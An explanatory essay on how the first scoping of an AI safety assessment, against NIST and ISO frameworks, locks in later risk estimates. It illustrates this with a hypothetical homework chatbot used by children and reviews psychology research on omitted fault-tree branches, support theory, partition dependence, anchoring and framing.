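# How the First Scoping of an AI System Shapes Later Safety Judgments

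## What is decided when an AI system is first scoped

A safety assessment of an AI system is an organised attempt to find out what harm the system could do, how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether the risk is low enough to accept. Before the assessment begins, someone has to decide where the system begins and ends, what people will use it for, whom it could affect, which possible problems the team will investigate, and how much risk is too much. These decisions make up the *scope* of the assessment, and every later number and test depends on them. It is an open question how far later work can correct a bad scope.

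A hypothetical company sells subscriptions to a chatbot that helps with homework. Only adults can hold an account, so the assessment team, with evening students in mind, lists the users as "adult subscribers". Parents then open accounts and let their children use the chatbot.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard numbered 31000, defines a *stakeholder* broadly as anyone who can affect a decision or merely feels affected by it. The narrower meaning that matters for safety is anyone the system can affect, including people who never use it. The child is a stakeholder of the homework chatbot, and so is the teacher who marks the child's work. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as the chatbot's tendency to answer questions about dieting as if the user were an adult. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system or one of its parts can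 go wrong, such as a filter for medical questions missing misspelled words. A hazard can exist without any failure, because the chatbot can work exactly as its designers intended and still hurt a ten-year-old.

### From the scope to the monitoring

The team uses the scope to list hazards, a step engineers call *hazard identification*. It then assigns each hazard a probability and a severity, and designs tests for the ones that look worst. Managers compare the results with a limit they set earlier, and approve or withhold the release. After release, staff monitor the system and sort the incidents users report.

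Because the scope says "adult subscribers", the chatbot's list of risks covers wrong explanations, leaked card details and copied essays. Testers write prompts as an adult student would, and the managers see good results and approve. Nobody is careless after the scoping step, but the complaint form offers three categories, and none of them fits a child who asked how to lose weight fast and followed the answer.

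The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds the same dependence into its voluntary framework for AI risk. *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping is the scoping step, and NIST describes its outcomes as the basis for measuring and managing. Eight of the thirteen entries on evaluating a system include the phrase "as identified in the map function". Mapping should also give an organisation enough information to make a first go/no-go decision, so a project can get initial approval before anyone has measured anything.

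Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the planning stage determines which kinds of impact assessors emphasise, whom they talk to, what tools they use and how they measure success. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that a whole assessment may become invalid if its assumptions about the system's behaviour or safeguards turn out to be wrong. They add that assessors often leave such assumptions undocumented. The chatbot team at least wrote down "adult subscribers", so a reviewer can question that assumption.

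### The choices, and where the standards put them

*Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, gives the fullest procedure for product safety in general. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first step is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable consumers and others whom the product affects. The next steps, in order, are to identify the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce the risk. ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) applies to risks of every kind and is less specific. It puts scope, context and criteria before the risk assessment, and the scope includes "specific inclusions and exclusions".

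| Choice | NIST framework | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Map 3.3 (application scope), Map 4 (components, including third-party ones) | Defining the scope | No separate step |
| Intended use | Map 1.1 | Context | Second step |
| Foreseeable misuse | Introduction to Map (risks of use beyond the intended use) | No separate step | Second step |
| Stakeholders | Map 1.1 and 5.2 | Context | First step |
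| Failure modes | Map 3.2 and 5.1 | Risk identification | Third step |
| Acceptable risk | Map 1.5 | Defining risk criteria | Tolerable risk, applied in the fourth step |

The *system boundary* of the chatbot could include only the language model, or also the app, the payment system and a search tool from another supplier. Ziosi and colleagues find little practical guidance on setting this boundary for systems that combine parts from several vendors, and they expect blind spots where the parts connect.

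The supplier largely determines what counts as a product's *intended use*. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines the term as use in line with the information that comes with the product, or with general patterns of use if there is no such information. A line in the terms of service that limits accounts to adults is therefore enough to make a child's use unintended.

That makes *foreseeable misuse* an important term. Guide 51 defines it as any use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", and a note includes children among the users to consider. A team that followed the guide would have to think about a child using the tablet on the kitchen table. The newer AI standard, ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is less clear. It has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses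 and foreseeable misuse. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) adopted the definition from Guide 51 but tied it to the predictable behaviour of "intended users", while keeping the note about children. On a strict reading of the draft definition, a child who borrows an adult's account is not an intended user, so her behaviour is not foreseeable misuse, although the team could still record it as an unintended use.

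An AI system's *stakeholders* include many people besides its users. Ziosi and colleagues cite an engineering standard whose list for a self-driving car includes drivers, pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) cautions that using AI can itself introduce additional stakeholders. A list that was complete for a printed textbook may therefore be too short for a chatbot that teaches the same material.

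In practice, the choice of which *failure modes* to look for begins during scoping, although the standards place it in the next step, when the team identifies hazards. ISO counts the selection of assessment tools and techniques as part of planning the scope, and a team that picks a method for finding broken components has already partly decided which failures it will find.

The last choice is the *criterion for acceptable risk*. Older industries state theirs as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Developers of the most capable AI models more often set thresholds for what a model can do, or ask how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. The amount of added risk they find depends on the baseline. If the chatbot's makers compare each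 version only with the previous one, and children were already using that one, the comparison will show no added risk.

Scoping can determine whether a system gets a full assessment. The final draft of standard 42005 lets an organisation reserve full impact assessments for "high-risk" systems and use a shorter form to identify them. A homework aid for adults could easily fail to qualify as high-risk. Ziosi and colleagues see the same danger in laws that sort AI systems into risk classes, where a wrong class at the start leads to a wrong scope afterwards.

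All of this wording may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. ISO 31000 is also under revision, and ISO's *Risk management* (2026) had reached the committee draft stage in January 2026.

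### Two senses of "frame"

People who write about risk use the word "frame" in two senses. In psychology, a frame is the wording of a question or a fact. "The chatbot answers 97 questions in 100 correctly" and "the chatbot gets 3 questions in 100 wrong" state the same finding, and a reader who judges the first more favorably shows a *framing effect*. In risk management, a frame is the set of things being examined. NIST uses the word in the title of *Framing Risk* (2023) and in its description of mapping as establishing the context "to frame risks".

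It is clearer to keep "framing effect" for the influence of wording and "scope" for the set of things examined, since the two problems have different remedies. A reader can undo a framing effect alone, by stating the sentence the other way round. Rewording the chatbot's hazard list will not add the missing child, because that information has to come from outside the list. Both problems can occur in one sentence. "How likely is the chatbot to harm a subscriber?" has a tone that may sway the answer, and it also leaves out everyone who does not subscribe.

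### What an omitted hazard does to the arithmetic

Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and NIST likewise speaks of a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Neither definition fixes a formula. The simplest one multiplies the two quantities for each hazard and adds up the products:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a hazard leading to harm within, say, a year, s is the severity of that harm in some common unit, and n is the number of hazards on the list. The formula assumes that one unit can measure every kind of harm and that the hazards do not overlap. Real assessments are rougher. Wisakanto and colleagues, for instance, recommend broad bands of likelihood and severity for AI systems instead of exact values. The sum includes only the hazards on the list.

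With invented numbers, the chatbot's risk might look like this:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong explanation costs a student marks | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Card details leak | 0.02 | 200 | 4 |
| A student submits the chatbot's essay and faces a penalty | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total of the listed hazards** | | | **12** |
| A child acts on advice meant for an adult (not listed) | 0.05 | 400 | 20 |
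| **True total** | | | **32** |

Suppose the company works hard and halves the risk of everything on its list. Its own figures fall from 12 to 6, a cut of 50%. The true risk falls from 32 to 26, which is about 19%. More generally, if the listed hazards carry L units, the omitted ones M units, and the company removes a fraction f of the listed risk, the true reduction is

f × L / (L + M)

For the chatbot, L / (L + M) is 12/32, so eliminating every hazard on the company's list would reduce the true risk by only 37.5%. Reducing the listed hazards also makes the reported figure less accurate in relative terms. The true risk was 2.7 times the reported risk before the improvements and is 4.3 times the reported risk afterwards. If the managers' limit is 15 units, the product passes both times, even though the true risk is well above the limit before and after the improvements.

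The calculation assumes that the safeguards do not affect the omitted hazard. Some would reduce it by chance, as a general filter on medical advice might. Others could make it worse. For example, to prevent copied essays, the company might have the chatbot talk students through the problem instead of giving answers, which would give children longer conversations with it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 cautions against measures that reduce one risk and create another, but a team can check for this only among hazards it knows about. The guide acknowledges this limit by defining "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and it calls the popular idea of protection from all hazards a misunderstanding.

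### Lock-in and how to measure it

An incomplete first list is normal and need not do lasting damage. *Lock-in* occurs when a conclusion based on the original scope stays the same despite evidence that should have changed it. If nobody has yet learned that children use the chatbot, the estimate of 12 is wrong but not locked in. It is also not locked in if the company investigates, finds that children hardly ever use the chatbot, and keeps the estimate for that reason.

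Lock-in comes in degrees, and a simple ratio expresses them. The *share of the correction made* is the distance a judgment moved, divided by the distance the missing information should have moved it:

share = (new judgment − old judgment) / (correct judgment − old judgment)

Suppose the company's risk officer reads a report about child users and raises the estimate from 12 to 17. The correct figure is 32, so the officer has moved 5 of the 20 units needed, a share of 0.25. A share of 0 means complete lock-in, 1 means full correction, more than 1 means the officer overreacted, and a negative share means the estimate moved in the wrong direction.

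A practical weakness of the ratio is that someone must know the correct judgment. An experimenter who has removed an item from a list can often work it out. After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct what the earlier evidence warranted when they already know the outcome.

Whether a partial correction changes the decision also depends on the limit. The officer's partial revision to 17 units is enough to stop the release if the limit is 15, but not if it is 18, even though the evidence is the same.

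### Two expectations about the first scope

One might expect the first scope to decide the outcome. Each step works from the one before, so a hazard missing from the list gets no estimate and no test, and the absence of bad test results then looks like good news. Provisions for reassessment may not help much, because somebody has to notice a reason to reassess. The final draft of standard 42005, for instance, calls for reassessment when a system's users change, to be done before the organisation makes the change. But here parents made the change at home without telling anyone, and the company made none.

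The opposing view is that iteration repairs a poor start, and both NIST and ISO rely on this. NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in any order once governance is in place, and wants mapping to continue as circumstances change. It provides for tracking "unanticipated" risks and responding to previously unknown ones, and asks for channels through which users and affected communities can report problems. ISO notes that risk management is often presented as sequential but "in practice it is iterative", and wants organisations to keep reviewing even their initial criteria. On this view, a short first list may be sensible, since a month of real use can teach a company more than another month of meetings. For example, the chatbot's logs would soon show that children were using it, from their spelling and the hours they were online.

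Ziosi and colleagues find the tension between early specification and continuous revision especially sharp for general-purpose AI, where developers keep changing the system and may not know enough at the start to set firm objectives. If the first scope decides the outcome, support staff will file the first parent's complaint as a breach of the adults-only rule, and the estimate will stay close to 12, a share near 0. If iteration works, the complaint will reopen the question of who the users are, and the estimate will climb towards 32 over the following reviews.

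## How people judge a list with failure modes missing

The homework chatbot's list of risks had three entries. Suppose the team had added a fourth, "all other problems", and asked an outside reviewer to assign it a number. A careful reviewer could choose a number large enough to account for the child left off the list, without naming her. Such an entry is called a *catch-all category*. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people use it this way. Many of the tests involve a *fault tree*, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into its possible causes.

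### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012) reprints the best-known of these tests, first published in 1978. In it, college students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays of at least a minute, all caused by the car not starting, were due to each branch. Their numbers had to add up to 100.

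Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree with only the battery, fuel and engine branches, and 26 saw one with only starting, ignition and mischief. Both shortened trees kept the catch-all branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces the instructions, which told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

Students who saw the full tree attributed .195 of the delays to the starting system, .144 to the ignition, .051 to mischief and .078 to other problems. Removing branches from the tree does not change how often those problems cause delays, so students whose tree lacked starting, ignition and mischief should have given "other" the sum of all four figures, .468. They gave it .140. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen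 saw the full tree and 16 saw the one with battery, fuel and engine.

| Who judged, and which branches they saw | People | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" after full correction | "Other" as judged | Share of the correction made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 29 | .078 | .468 | .140 | 16% |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 26 | .078 | .611 | .227 | 28% |
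| Mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 16 | .060 | .441 | .215 | 41% |

Students gave the rest of the missing share to the branches still listed. They put the battery at .264 on the full tree and .432 on the short one, and the fuel system rose from .193 to .309.

Even 16% may overstate how much the students noticed. Because the answers had to add up to 100, "other" would have gone up even if nobody had noticed a gap. A student who kept the same relative weights for battery, fuel, engine and other, and scaled them up to total 100, would have given "other" .128, only slightly less than the actual .140. The same scaling would have raised the mechanics' figure only to .097, so their .215 does suggest that they noticed something was missing.

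The figures for mechanics come from very few people, though. If one of the 16 had answered 60 instead of 20, the group's average would have risen by 2.5 points and its share of the correction from 41% to 47%. The benchmark for mechanics comes from only 13 others. Nobody checked either group's opinions against repair records, so the comparison measures only how consistent the groups were with each other.

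Slovic and colleagues report a second study that repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures from all causes together to be less likely. For a safety assessment, this error is worse than misjudging only how the risk divides among hazards, because a limit on acceptable risk applies to the total.

Ofir (2000) found in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were less biased than people who knew less, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found a similar error in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, where physicians who read short descriptions of patients tended to discount diagnoses and outcomes that the question did not specify.

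All these people were judging causes they already knew about. Any student who drives would have recognised the branch for a broken starter. The experiments therefore measure how much weight people give to familiar problems that are missing from the list. A reviewer who has never considered that children might use the chatbot is in a worse position, but we can't tell from the car data how much worse.

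### Did the students simply trust the author?

One could argue that the students behaved sensibly. Someone who draws a fault tree for cars presumably knows about cars and includes the common causes, so a missing branch is some evidence that the cause is rare. On this view, the students gave "other" a low figure because they reasonably trusted the tree, and whoever drew it is at fault.

The objection is a good one, and the warning in the instructions answers only part of it, because an author can admit that a list is incomplete and still be expected to have listed what matters most. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) directly tested whether trust, which they call credibility, explained the underestimate, alongside two other explanations. They varied the story people were given about where the tree came from. If readers were relying on the author, they should have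 put more into "other" when the source was less credible. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimate to credibility.

Russo and Kolzow found more support for *availability*, the tendency to judge a cause as likely when examples come to mind easily. A named branch brings examples to mind, while "all other problems" brings up hardly any. To isolate its effect, they separately observed people generating the causes of a fault and concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood.

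*Ambiguity*, their remaining explanation, made the problem worse wherever a cause could belong to more than one category. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, for example, a reader may reasonably count a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor under "battery". That raises the figure for batteries even though nobody has forgotten anything. The chatbot's list has the same weakness. A reviewer could file a child who follows harmful dieting advice under "wrong explanations". The number for that entry would then include her case, but its tests would still check only algebra.

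The credibility result weakens the objection but does not rule it out for every kind of list. People can draw on their own experience of cars, whatever they think of the author. A manager reading a hazard list for an unfamiliar AI system has much less experience to draw on and may well rely more on the people who wrote it. That would be understandable, but if the list omits a large hazard, the manager's estimate will be too low whether they trusted the author or forgot the hazard.

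### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such errors. They proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a *support*, s(A), which stands for the strength of the evidence a person has for it. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is

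P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's other main assumption concerns a description H that covers two separate possibilities, H₁ and H₂:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

People can judge a hypothesis to be more likely when its parts are spelled out, which psychologists call *unpacking*. For example, people rate death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" as more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing. The total can rise further when people judge each part separately.

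The inequality also fits two other results from the car study. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that part of the tree seem more important. Adding detail moves a judgment from the left of the inequality to the middle, and splitting a branch moves it to the right.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether unpacking works as a hint, since people may think that a questioner who mentions cancer must have a reason. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100, even though a telephone digit gives no hint about the answer.

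Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, measured how much support a possibility loses when it disappears into "something else". They told 115 Stanford students and staff that a certain student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and mentioned one course the student had taken. Participants then judged the probability of each major separately. The four answers should total 100%, but only seven of the 115 people had a total of 100% or less. While someone is judging "economics", the other three majors merge into "not economics" and lose weight. Koehler and colleagues express the loss as a discount weight w between 0 and 1:

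s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D))

A weight of 1 means that the hidden possibilities count in full, and 0 means that they count for nothing.

The same idea can be applied to the car study. Let N be the total that the full-tree group gave to the branches still visible on a short tree, and let O be the total that "other" should have received. Then

w = (judged "other" / judged total of the visible branches) × (N / O)

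For the students who saw battery, fuel and engine, the weight is (.140/.857) × (.533/.468), or about 0.19. For those who saw starting, ignition and mischief, it is (.227/.773) × (.390/.611), also about 0.19. The match may be partly luck, since the groups had only 29 and 26 students. But it suggests that the two groups were equally inattentive, and that one made 28% of the correction and the other 16% only because their trees were missing different amounts. For the mechanics, the weight is about 0.35.

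We can use these weights to guess how a reviewer would judge the chatbot's list. The three listed hazards carry 12 units of risk, and the 20 units of harm to children belong under "all other problems." We assume that the reviewer's sense of the evidence is proportional to those units. We also assume that the reviewer knows children sometimes borrow their parents' accounts, but discounts unlisted problems as much as the students did. "All other problems" then gets 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 units, which is 24% of the reviewer's total, when it should be 62.5%.

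The reviewer's total is 15.8 units, just above the managers' limit of 15, so the catch-all would stop the release. The company would probably respond by working on the listed hazards. Once it had halved the listed risk to 6 units, the reviewer's total would drop to 9.8 and the product would pass, even though the true risk would be 26 units.

Collecting more evidence on the listed hazards could make the discount steeper. Koehler and colleagues found that w falls as the support for the possibility under judgment rises, roughly in a straight line:

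w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant

In their experiment, the four probabilities added up to more when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suit any social science student, than when it was physics or French literature. If this carries over to hazard lists, a team with a lot of material on wrong explanations will give even less thought to other hazards. None of these studies tested this with safety engineers.

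### The drift towards an even split

The number of categories on a form can sway even a reviewer who remembers every hazard. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by giving each listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. These equal starting probabilities are an *ignorance prior*, and the resulting error is called *partition dependence* because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. The process resembles anchoring, in which a number someone has already considered pulls a later estimate toward it, except that here the number comes from the layout of the question.

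Fox and Clemen demonstrated the drift toward an even split in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading decision analysts were susceptible too, which matters because such experts design the forms on which other people enter their probabilities. Fox and Clemen also argue that availability, ambiguity and the wish to please an experimenter cannot fully explain the drift, so the even split is probably a separate cause of error.

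*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the judgment as a weighted mix of a person's support for an event and the ignorance prior. In a simple version,

judged share = λ × even share + (1 − λ) × believed share

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the drift. Take a reviewer of the chatbot who correctly believes that 62.5% of the risk lies outside the three listed hazards, and set λ at one half for illustration.

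| How the form divides the question | Lines for unlisted hazards | Even share | Judged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three listed hazards and one catch-all | 1 of 4 | 25% | 44% |
| The same, with "wrong explanations" split into maths, science and history | 1 of 6 | 17% | 40% |
| Three listed hazards, with the catch-all split into children, other non-subscribers and anything else | 3 of 6 | 50% | 56% |

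The reviewer's belief is the same in every row. A team that knows a lot about wrong explanations will tend to list them on more lines, and this alone lowers the figure for everything the team knows little about.

The drift can also raise estimates for "other". Cutting the car tree from seven lines to four raises the even share of each line from 14% to 25%, so the drift may account for some of the rise in "other" that looks like a correction. It could also make people overestimate "other" when a list is nearly complete. Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the number of categories still affected untrained people who gave a lower and an upper probability.

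### Newer tests

No modern study seems to have repeated the car experiment with large groups and a preregistered analysis plan. This gap matters because the result rests on 55 students and 16 mechanics who were given shortened trees. Later fault tree studies support the result, but they also date from a time when samples were smaller and methods looser.

Ding and Feldman tested partition dependence more strictly in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. Some participants judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, a wording that suggests two outcomes, and their median answer was 24%. Others judged the chance that the hottest day of the next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven outcomes, and their median was 15%. In another study, participants read part of a recommendation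 letter and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 50% when it suggested ten.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, though most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. A question about share prices showed no clear effect, and neither did a choice between a certain $10 and a chance of $50. In the replication, 21% took the gamble with one wording and 24% with the other, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. The gamble was on the same kind of share-price event for which the wording had failed to shift people's estimates, so there was little bias that could have affected their choice. The result therefore doesn't show that the bias stays in people's estimates and does not reach their decisions.

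*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) also gives recent, conditional support for unpacking. Breaking a description into its parts raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel when they answered in percentages, but not when they answered in metric tons. Tversky and Koehler similarly found stronger effects for probabilities than for frequencies. A risk team might therefore ask "how many children a year?" instead of "how likely?", though I would not expect too much from rewording alone, since people in the car experiment still made large errors when asked for the number of delays in every 100.

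### Extending the tree

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found that managers judging a problem in their own industry also underestimated the catch-all. If people neglect causes they cannot see, the obvious remedy is to have them write more causes down. Dubé-Rioux and Russo asked people to add further causes of their own to the tree before estimating, and this reduced the bias.

A study of search and rescue suggests how far such an exercise moves trained people. When a hiker or hunter goes missing, planners draw a search area, divide it into segments, and assign a probability to each segment and to the "rest of the world", their catch-all category. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, reports that the most common reason for a long search is that the person had left the area and the planners were slow to extend it. A low initial probability for the rest of the world contributes to the delay.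 For example, if planners start at 17% and their search has an even chance of finding anyone inside the area, finding no one raises the probability only to 29%. If they had started at 40%, it would have risen to 57%.

Hill gave 32 trained planners a map and an invented case of a missing deer hunter. Half judged five segments inside the search area, and half judged five routes by which the hunter could have left it. The planners who judged routes raised their average estimate of the probability that he was outside the search area from .19 to .22, while those who judged segments lowered theirs from .16 to .14. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = .038), but only 11 of the 32 planners showed an unpacking effect, and long experience did not protect against it. Because the case was invented, nobody can tell whether .22 was more accurate than .19.

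Asking for a long list of extra causes can backfire. In one of Ofir's experiments, people asked for more reasons for a failure gave *less* weight to "all other problems" than people asked for fewer. The longer task felt harder, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there was little else to find. Further experiments showed that people who knew little about the subject relied on how easy the recall felt, while people who knew more relied on what they had recalled. A request for twenty more hazards may therefore help a child-safety specialist but mislead a new member of the chatbot team, who can think of only four and concludes that the list is nearly complete.

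The choice of examples matters too. In experiments, the psychologist Wisniewski and co-workers found that unpacking an event into atypical instances lowered its judged probability, contrary to support theory. If the chatbot's form reads "all other problems, such as a pupil quoting the chatbot in a wedding speech", reviewers may well give that line a lower probability than they would if it had no example. A form that gives "a subscriber's child uses the chatbot alone" its own line and its own probability estimate should do better, but somebody has to think of that case before the form goes out.

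## How first numbers and question wording move risk estimates

A reviewer with a complete list of hazards still has to put a number on each one, and has often seen a number already. The previous version of the chatbot had a risk score, a colleague may have guessed aloud, and the managers have announced their limit. Any of these numbers can anchor the reviewer's estimate. The wording of the question can also move the estimate, even when the reviewer has seen no number.

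### The standard anchoring experiment

Experimenters usually ask first whether a quantity is above or below some number, the anchor, and then ask for an estimate of the quantity. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gives two typical examples of the first question: whether the Rio Grande is longer or shorter than 5,000 miles, and whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born each day in the United States. The river is 1,885 miles long and 10,267 babies are born each day, but people who have just considered the anchors tend to guess too high for the river and too low for the births.

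A second group usually gets a different anchor for the same quantity. The *anchoring index* then compares the gap between the groups' answers with the gap between their anchors:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the homework company asks two groups of reviewers how many of every 1,000 adult accounts a child also uses. One group first decides whether the number is above or below 10, and the other whether it is above or below 90. The first group's median estimate is 22 and the second group's is 50. The index is (50 − 22) / (90 − 10), or 0.35. An index of 0 would mean the anchors made no difference, and 1 would mean the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

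Researchers can calculate the index without knowing the true number, so it is useful for risks that have no track record. When they do know the true number, they can also score individuals. One score that Röseler and colleagues used treats the anchor as the old judgment and measures how far a person's estimate moved from it toward the true number, as a share of the full distance.

A simple model connects the two measures. If people mix the anchor with what they would have said without it,

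estimate = k × anchor + (1 − k) × unanchored estimate

then the index equals k. If the unanchored estimate would have been correct, the share of the correction made is 1 − k, so an index of 0.35 corresponds to a share of 0.65.

In an anchoring experiment, researchers first ask people whether a quantity is above or below a given number. A manager who asks whether the chatbot's risk is above or below the limit of 15 units is unintentionally asking the same kind of question, with the limit as the anchor.

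### When the pull weakens

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, combined 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was 0.825 in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a person who saw the high anchor gives a larger estimate than a person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The effect stayed large after corrections for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to favor striking results over dull ones.

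However, the average doesn't reliably predict the effect in any single case. About 94% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something else (such as a weight before a question about length), or when people saw it only incidentally. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) explains how incidental anchoring differs from ordinary anchoring. Telling people that the world's most expensive car costs $5 million and then asking about a new BMW is ordinary anchoring, which many credible studies support. It is doubtful that an unrelated number in the background has the same effect.

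Payment for accuracy, attempts at debiasing and hints about the direction of the error were also associated with smaller anchoring effects in the meta-analysis. But studies that pay people may differ from other studies in other ways too. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such conditions directly in a preregistered study of 1,968 people. Debiasing still helped, but payment and hints about direction made little or no difference. Anchors that carried less information about the answer had less effect, while mental load made anchoring stronger. On this evidence, a bonus for accurate risk scores would probably do little to reduce anchoring, and a reviewer handling several assessments at once is more susceptible to it than one with a lighter workload.

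The metastudy also found larger effects from more extreme anchors, but a larger effect can occur even when people follow the anchors less closely. If the company had used anchors of 1 and 901 and got medians of 15 and 105, the gap between the medians would have grown from 28 to 90, but the index would have fallen from 0.35 to 0.10.

Anchoring should be strong when a risk officer starts from the previous version's score, because the score is in the right units, it is relevant to the question, and the officer is deliberately looking at it.

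### What psychologists dispute

The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. People start at the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. If the risk officer finds anything between 17 and 45 units plausible, they stop at 17 when they start from 12 and at 45 when they start from 60.

On this account, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the river was either shorter than a high anchor, set at twice its true length, or longer than a low anchor, set at half its true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres more after the high anchors than after the low ones. People with a two-minute limit worked about twice as fast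 as the others, but their anchoring was not significantly stronger. They may not have felt hurried, since they reported no more time pressure than the others, but the other three studies also found no effect of time.

According to a rival account, *selective accessibility*, an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Röseler and colleagues think earlier work has falsified this account, and the metastudy's results also fit it poorly. The results fit the adjustment account better, and Röseler and colleagues expect some other version of that account to succeed. The four studies suggest that giving a safety team more time would not help much.

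It is also unclear whether some people are reliably harder to anchor than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people answered more than one anchoring question. If susceptibility were a stable trait, people who stayed close to one anchor should stay close to the next, but the average correlation between questions was only .126. With correlations that low, a company would need about 28 such questions to give each reviewer a score with a reliability of .80, a common standard. Even then, the score might measure something else, since many of the tasks with higher correlations mostly measured a general tendency to give large numbers.

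Warning people about anchoring may not protect them either. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat a 2006 study by Epley and Gilovich. One had mixed results, and the other failed to replicate the study and found evidence against the idea that a warning changes how far people adjust from numbers they produced themselves.

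### Sure options and gambles

Wording can also change which of two safeguards a team prefers. Suppose 600 children use the chatbot and the company can afford only one of two fixes. The first will certainly protect 200 of them. The second has a one-in-three chance of protecting all 600 and a two-in-three chance of protecting nobody. A memo could instead describe the same fixes by how many children they leave exposed. The first will certainly leave 400 exposed, and the second has a one-in-three chance of leaving nobody exposed and a two-in-three chance of leaving all 600 exposed. People tend to prefer the certain option in the first description and the gamble in the second, an effect psychologists call *risky-choice framing*.

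One good objection to calling this irrational is that "protects 200" leaves out the other 400, so a reader might reasonably take it to mean "at least 200". The first memo also gives only a good outcome for the certain option, but both a good and a bad one for the gamble. If this objection is right, the effect should disappear once both memos state that the fix protects 200 children and leaves 400 exposed.

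DeKay and Dou tested this in 2024 with 18 combinations of descriptions. They found an effect even when the descriptions were complete, but only 97 people had chosen between completely described options. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched US census data, 477 of whom made that kind of choice. Mismatched descriptions explained part of the framing effect, as the objection predicts, but an effect remained when the descriptions were matched and complete.

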